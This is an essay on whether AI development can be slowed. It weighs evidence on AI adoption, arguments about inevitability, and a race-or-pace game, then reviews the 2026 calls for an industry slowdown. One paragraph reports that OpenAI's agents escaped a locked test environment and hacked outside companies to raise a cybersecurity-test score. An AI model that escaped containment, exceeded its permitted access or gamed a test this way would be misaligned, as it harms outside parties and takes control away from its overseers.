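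However, the adopters were larger, more technical and already growing faster before they bought any AI. Comparing them with later adopters removes some of that difference, but a firm might both buy software and hire people because it expects a good year. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp, the payments company that supplied the spending data.

In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) got a different result for large listed companies. They searched earnings calls and paired 1,296 companies that repeatedly described using AI with similar ones that hadn't. Afterwards, the adopters' revenue and employment each grew about one percentage point a year more slowly on average. After ChatGPT's release, the difference in revenue growth disappeared, but the adopters' employment still grew 0.7 points more slowly. Their revenue per employee began to grow faster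 than the other companies', although that result is only marginally significant. A company can talk about AI to investors without using it much, or use it without mentioning it.

The two studies have conflicting results on jobs, perhaps because heavy spenders among Ramp's customers differ from listed companies that mention AI on a call. Both measure growth rather than survival, so neither shows whether companies that don't adopt AI fail. Rice and Guerrini's result also shows that a firm's interests can differ from its workers', since a company can raise its revenue per employee by hiring fewer people.

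Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three. In the translation agency example, by contrast, AI cut costs by a third. A gap of 1.4 percent between competitors would matter, but most firms would have time to respond to it. But the average could hide a few firms with much larger gains, and the executives' forecasts could easily be too low.

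All this evidence is going out of date quickly. The Danish records end in December 2024, when most users had chatbots that answered one request at a time. Woodbridge and O'Hare describe AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of steps, going from demonstrations to everyday products between October 2025 and May 2026. The Danish finding of no effect on pay is therefore weak evidence about people who use agents now. The American payroll data are more recent, and in them the gap for young workers widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Better models make AI more likely to transform a given field, but they don't make adopting it any safer, because they can also do more work without a user. When surveys show that people who work with agents earn more than their colleagues, the 9 percent pay gap in Denmark is a reason to check first whether they already earned more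 before they started using agents.

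## The argument that AI cannot be stopped, so one must race

A firm or worker deciding whether to use AI can reasonably take its arrival as given, but the laboratories that build it and the governments that could restrict it can't, because their choices help determine whether and how fast it arrives. Brand's line leaves out the steamroller's driver, who can slow down or stop.

The image also runs together three claims about advanced AI:

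- Somebody will build it whatever anyone does.
- No single company or country can stop it.
- All of them together couldn't stop it either.

When everyone at a football match is standing, a fan who sits down can't see, and the others stay standing. If everyone sat down, they would all see as well as before and be more comfortable. Similarly, even if no single laboratory or country can stop AI, all of them together might be able to.

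People who make the race argument often have evidence only about what happens to someone who stops alone. Qi (2026) reports a typical example in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*. In September, Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said there could be no moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China. That is a reason for the United States not to stop alone, but it does not apply to a moratorium that China also observes.

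### "Resistance is futile"

In a 2013 guide on his blog, The Frailest Thing, the technology and culture writer L. M. Sacasas wrote that people have a "Borg Complex" when they say or assume that resisting technology is futile. The Borg are aliens in *Star Trek* who tell their victims the same thing before absorbing them. Sacasas lists eight symptoms, and Brand's line shows at least one, announcing a bleak future for those who refuse to assimilate. Sacasas's example of this symptom is a warning that religious groups which fear technology "participate in their own demise". He thinks the complex can come from technological determinism, but also from apathy or having something to sell.

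Sacasas admits that applying the label to people doesn't refute them, since someone who says resistance is futile may be right. But some of the forecasts he collected have turned out badly. Phil Libin, then head of the software company Evernote, made a "firm prediction" that in as little as three years he would no longer wear glasses that lacked augmented information, and that doing so would seem "barbaric". He had been trying Google Glass, which Google stopped selling to consumers in 2015. Such glasses may still catch on, but many people resisted them without difficulty.

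When a forecast comes true, Sacasas asks whether it was a self-fulfilling prophecy. If officials believe that nothing can stop a technology, they don't regulate it, and opponents who hear the same thing give up. The technology then spreads with little opposition, so the people who called it unstoppable appear to have been right.

In a later essay in The Convivial Society, *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, Sacasas applies this to AI. Ohio State University has made AI use compulsory, Purdue University is making "AI competency" a graduation requirement, and software updates add AI functions that users didn't ask for. He finds it curious that people who are sure AI is inevitable use so much money and power to impose it.

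A university can sincerely expect AI to be everywhere and teach it for that reason, so this isn't quite the contradiction he suggests. But a compulsory course raises the number of people who use AI, and somebody will cite that number as proof that nothing could have stopped it. This explains the spread of AI products better than the building of new models, because a student who refuses to use a chatbot does nothing to slow OpenAI's next training run.

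Sacasas also quotes Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist. In 1976, eleven years before Brand's book, Weizenbaum wrote that the myth of inevitability is "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". He objected that it relieves everyone who believes it of responsibility, although "in fact there are actors". Sacasas adds that some actors have far more power than others, and that talk of inevitability is most useful to the powerful.

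Someone can reject the premise that AI is inevitable without supporting a pause. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow argues that AI's dominance is not inevitable, but he doesn't want a moratorium on AI. He wants to hold people responsible for what they do with it. He says someone who blows up a hospital should face a war crimes tribunal, whether or not a computer picked the target.

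### Competition without a driver

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, made the best case for technological determinism in a 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*. Critics mostly use the term as an insult, but Dafoe wanted to give the idea a mechanism. He argues that economic and military competition can push societies along much the same path whatever their members want. This resembles Heylighen's account of competing firms, except that the losers may be conquered as well as bankrupted. A country that rejects firearms, even for excellent reasons, may not survive if its neighbour adopts them.

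This is a serious reply to Sacasas, because the mechanism works whether or not anyone believes in it. A whole nation could reject the talk of inevitability and still lose a war to a better-armed rival. Dafoe also thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale. A historian who studies one invention closely finds people making choices, but those choices may matter much less over centuries and across many rival states.

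But competition has this effect only while the competitors can't agree to limit it. It also favours only technologies that make their owners stronger, and an AI system that its owner can't control may not. And a tendency that works over centuries is little help to a laboratory deciding whether to train its next model in November or January.

Countries have sometimes agreed to limit a technology that none of them could have limited alone. On 16 September 1987, the day after Viking published *The Media Lab*, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that gave them up by itself would have lost business to foreign manufacturers and hardly helped the ozone layer. The signatories agreed to cut back together and to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed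 out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production of the chemicals has almost ended.

Biological weapons are a more mixed case. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and an international convention banned the weapons in 1972. But the convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme.

One objection is that these technologies were much less profitable than AI. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, and germ weapons earned nobody any money. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to AI. No country has given up anything so valuable. AI's value would make an agreement on it harder to reach and more tempting to break.

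This argument has less force against a slowdown than against a ban, because companies could go on selling their existing models. The novelist Robin Sloan, in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), repeats a point often made by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, that today's models would keep businesses and researchers busy for decades. Investors might still lose money, because they have paid for growth that depends on better models.

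### Racing and pacing

A simple game shows how much the case for racing depends on the harm racing does to the racer. Two laboratories, or two countries, each choose to race or to pace, which means going slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The numbers below show how good each result is for you, and the other player faces the same numbers.

| | The other player paces | The other player races |
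|---|---|---|
| You pace | 3 | 1 |
| You race | 4 | 2 |

Racing gets you 4 instead of 3 if the other player paces, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player races. Racing is always the better choice, so both players race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios uses the term for the laboratories' situation.

Now suppose that racing ahead alone risks a disaster that would harm everyone, including the racer. Say this risk cuts the lone racer's 4 to 2.5 and the other numbers stay the same. If the other player paces, you now do better by pacing too, with 3 instead of 2.5. If the other player races, you still do better by racing. The two players can therefore settle into pacing together or racing together, depending on what each expects of the other.

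Let p be your estimate of the chance that the other player will pace. Pacing is then worth 3p + 1(1 − p) to you on average, or 1 + 2p. In the original table, racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. That is 1 more than pacing for any p, so racing is better whatever you expect the other player to do. With the danger included, racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p, and pacing is better when p is above two thirds.

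The self-fulfilling prophecy can therefore affect laboratories as well as the public. If each player thinks the other is 80 percent likely to pace, both should pace. But if confident speeches about the unstoppable race lower that estimate to 50 percent, both should race, even though nothing else has changed.

Fear of the rival matters too. If you thought being left behind would be a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 1, pacing would make sense only if you were more than 93 percent sure the other player would pace too.

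Brand's line assumes that being part of the steamroller is better than being part of the road, and that nothing bad happens to the people on the steamroller. This was a fair assumption for sponsors of the Media Lab, since a company that backed videotex risked only its own money.

Verification, meaning some way to check what the other player is doing, would help in either version of the game. Where racing alone is dangerous, a player who can see the other pacing has good reason to pace too. In the original table, a player who knows the other is pacing still does best by racing, but verification makes it possible to punish cheats. A penalty of 1.5 for racing would cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, and each player's payoff when both race from 2 to 0.5. Pacing would then be the better choice whatever the other player did.

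There are more than two real laboratories, they differ more than the two players do, and nobody knows the true payoffs. But the game still shows what the two sides disagree about. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". If he is right, the payoff of 4 for racing alone is about correct.

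An incident in July 2026 suggests that it is too high. Axios reports that OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then had to pause its model training because of what the agents had done.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them have now signed. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They therefore accept that no single actor can stop the race, but they don't conclude that all of them acting together couldn't. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing AI, so that the world has the option of buying time, but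 they don't ask any laboratory to slow down by itself.

Earlier in July, Sloan had joined a march in San Francisco with a more specific demand, that the head of every major laboratory promise to pause if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. A laboratory that made this promise would risk little, because it would never have to pause alone. Sloan quotes a similar statement from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, saying it expected that the company would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. Pausing if the others do is the sensible strategy in the version of the game that includes the danger, but it is a mistake in the original table unless a lone racer faces a penalty.

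On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace across the industry. The four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

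According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump rejected a slowdown because he saw AI as a contest with China. Two weeks later, he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord was voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

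On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says the risk of disaster from AI depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it, and rejects the idea that the risk is fixed. But he accepts much of the race argument. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

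In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay affects one training run, and Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks is a long delay for a product even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

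The delay is weak evidence that a laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind, because Anthropic gave up little of its research progress. It also supports the claim that no single laboratory can do much to slow the field. It will not be clear until after January whether rivals will take advantage of Anthropic's restraint.

Amodei's main proposal for slowing everyone down is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months. The effect is small because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly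 worse. Both estimates fall well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted, though they come from the same AI Futures Project model and so don't confirm each other.

Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version by itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this close to doing nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. He had taken Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 is more accurate.

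Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei hopes to lead the industry and set an example on safety that competitors will copy. He calls this a "race to the top", though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is then encouraging its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as safety. Competitors can't easily tell whether a laboratory is racing to set a good example or to win.

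Sacks attacked from the other side. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his charge that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while the many businesses that make small custom models can't. This is a fair warning about how to write the law, because Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier models but a careless definition could include much smaller ones. But the charge doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, because a rule can protect the public and also suit the company that proposed it. The charge also fits the waiting period poorly, since waiting would slow the biggest laboratories most.

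Other laboratories also want shared limits, but none proposes to stop. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen could not point to any new laws.

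### China

An American law would penalise American developers for racing, but not Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume work, but as slowly as he could without losing the race.

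Either plan needs a way to check on the other side. Within the United States, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as bank regulators place supervisors inside banks, and Anthropic has begun to do this. The two countries have much less to build on so far for checking on each other. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but each government would choose what to report. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows what a determined government can hide when nobody inspects it.

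Amodei also wants to keep American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips, while seeking China's cooperation on safety. The experts whom Qi quotes in *Global Times* say that Americans share the aim of containing China whether or not they want to slow down. A state-run newspaper has its own reasons to print that, but Chinese leaders may well believe it. The controls gain time if China was going to race anyway, but they make an agreement harder if China might have been willing to moderate its pace, because it would be agreeing to stay in second place.
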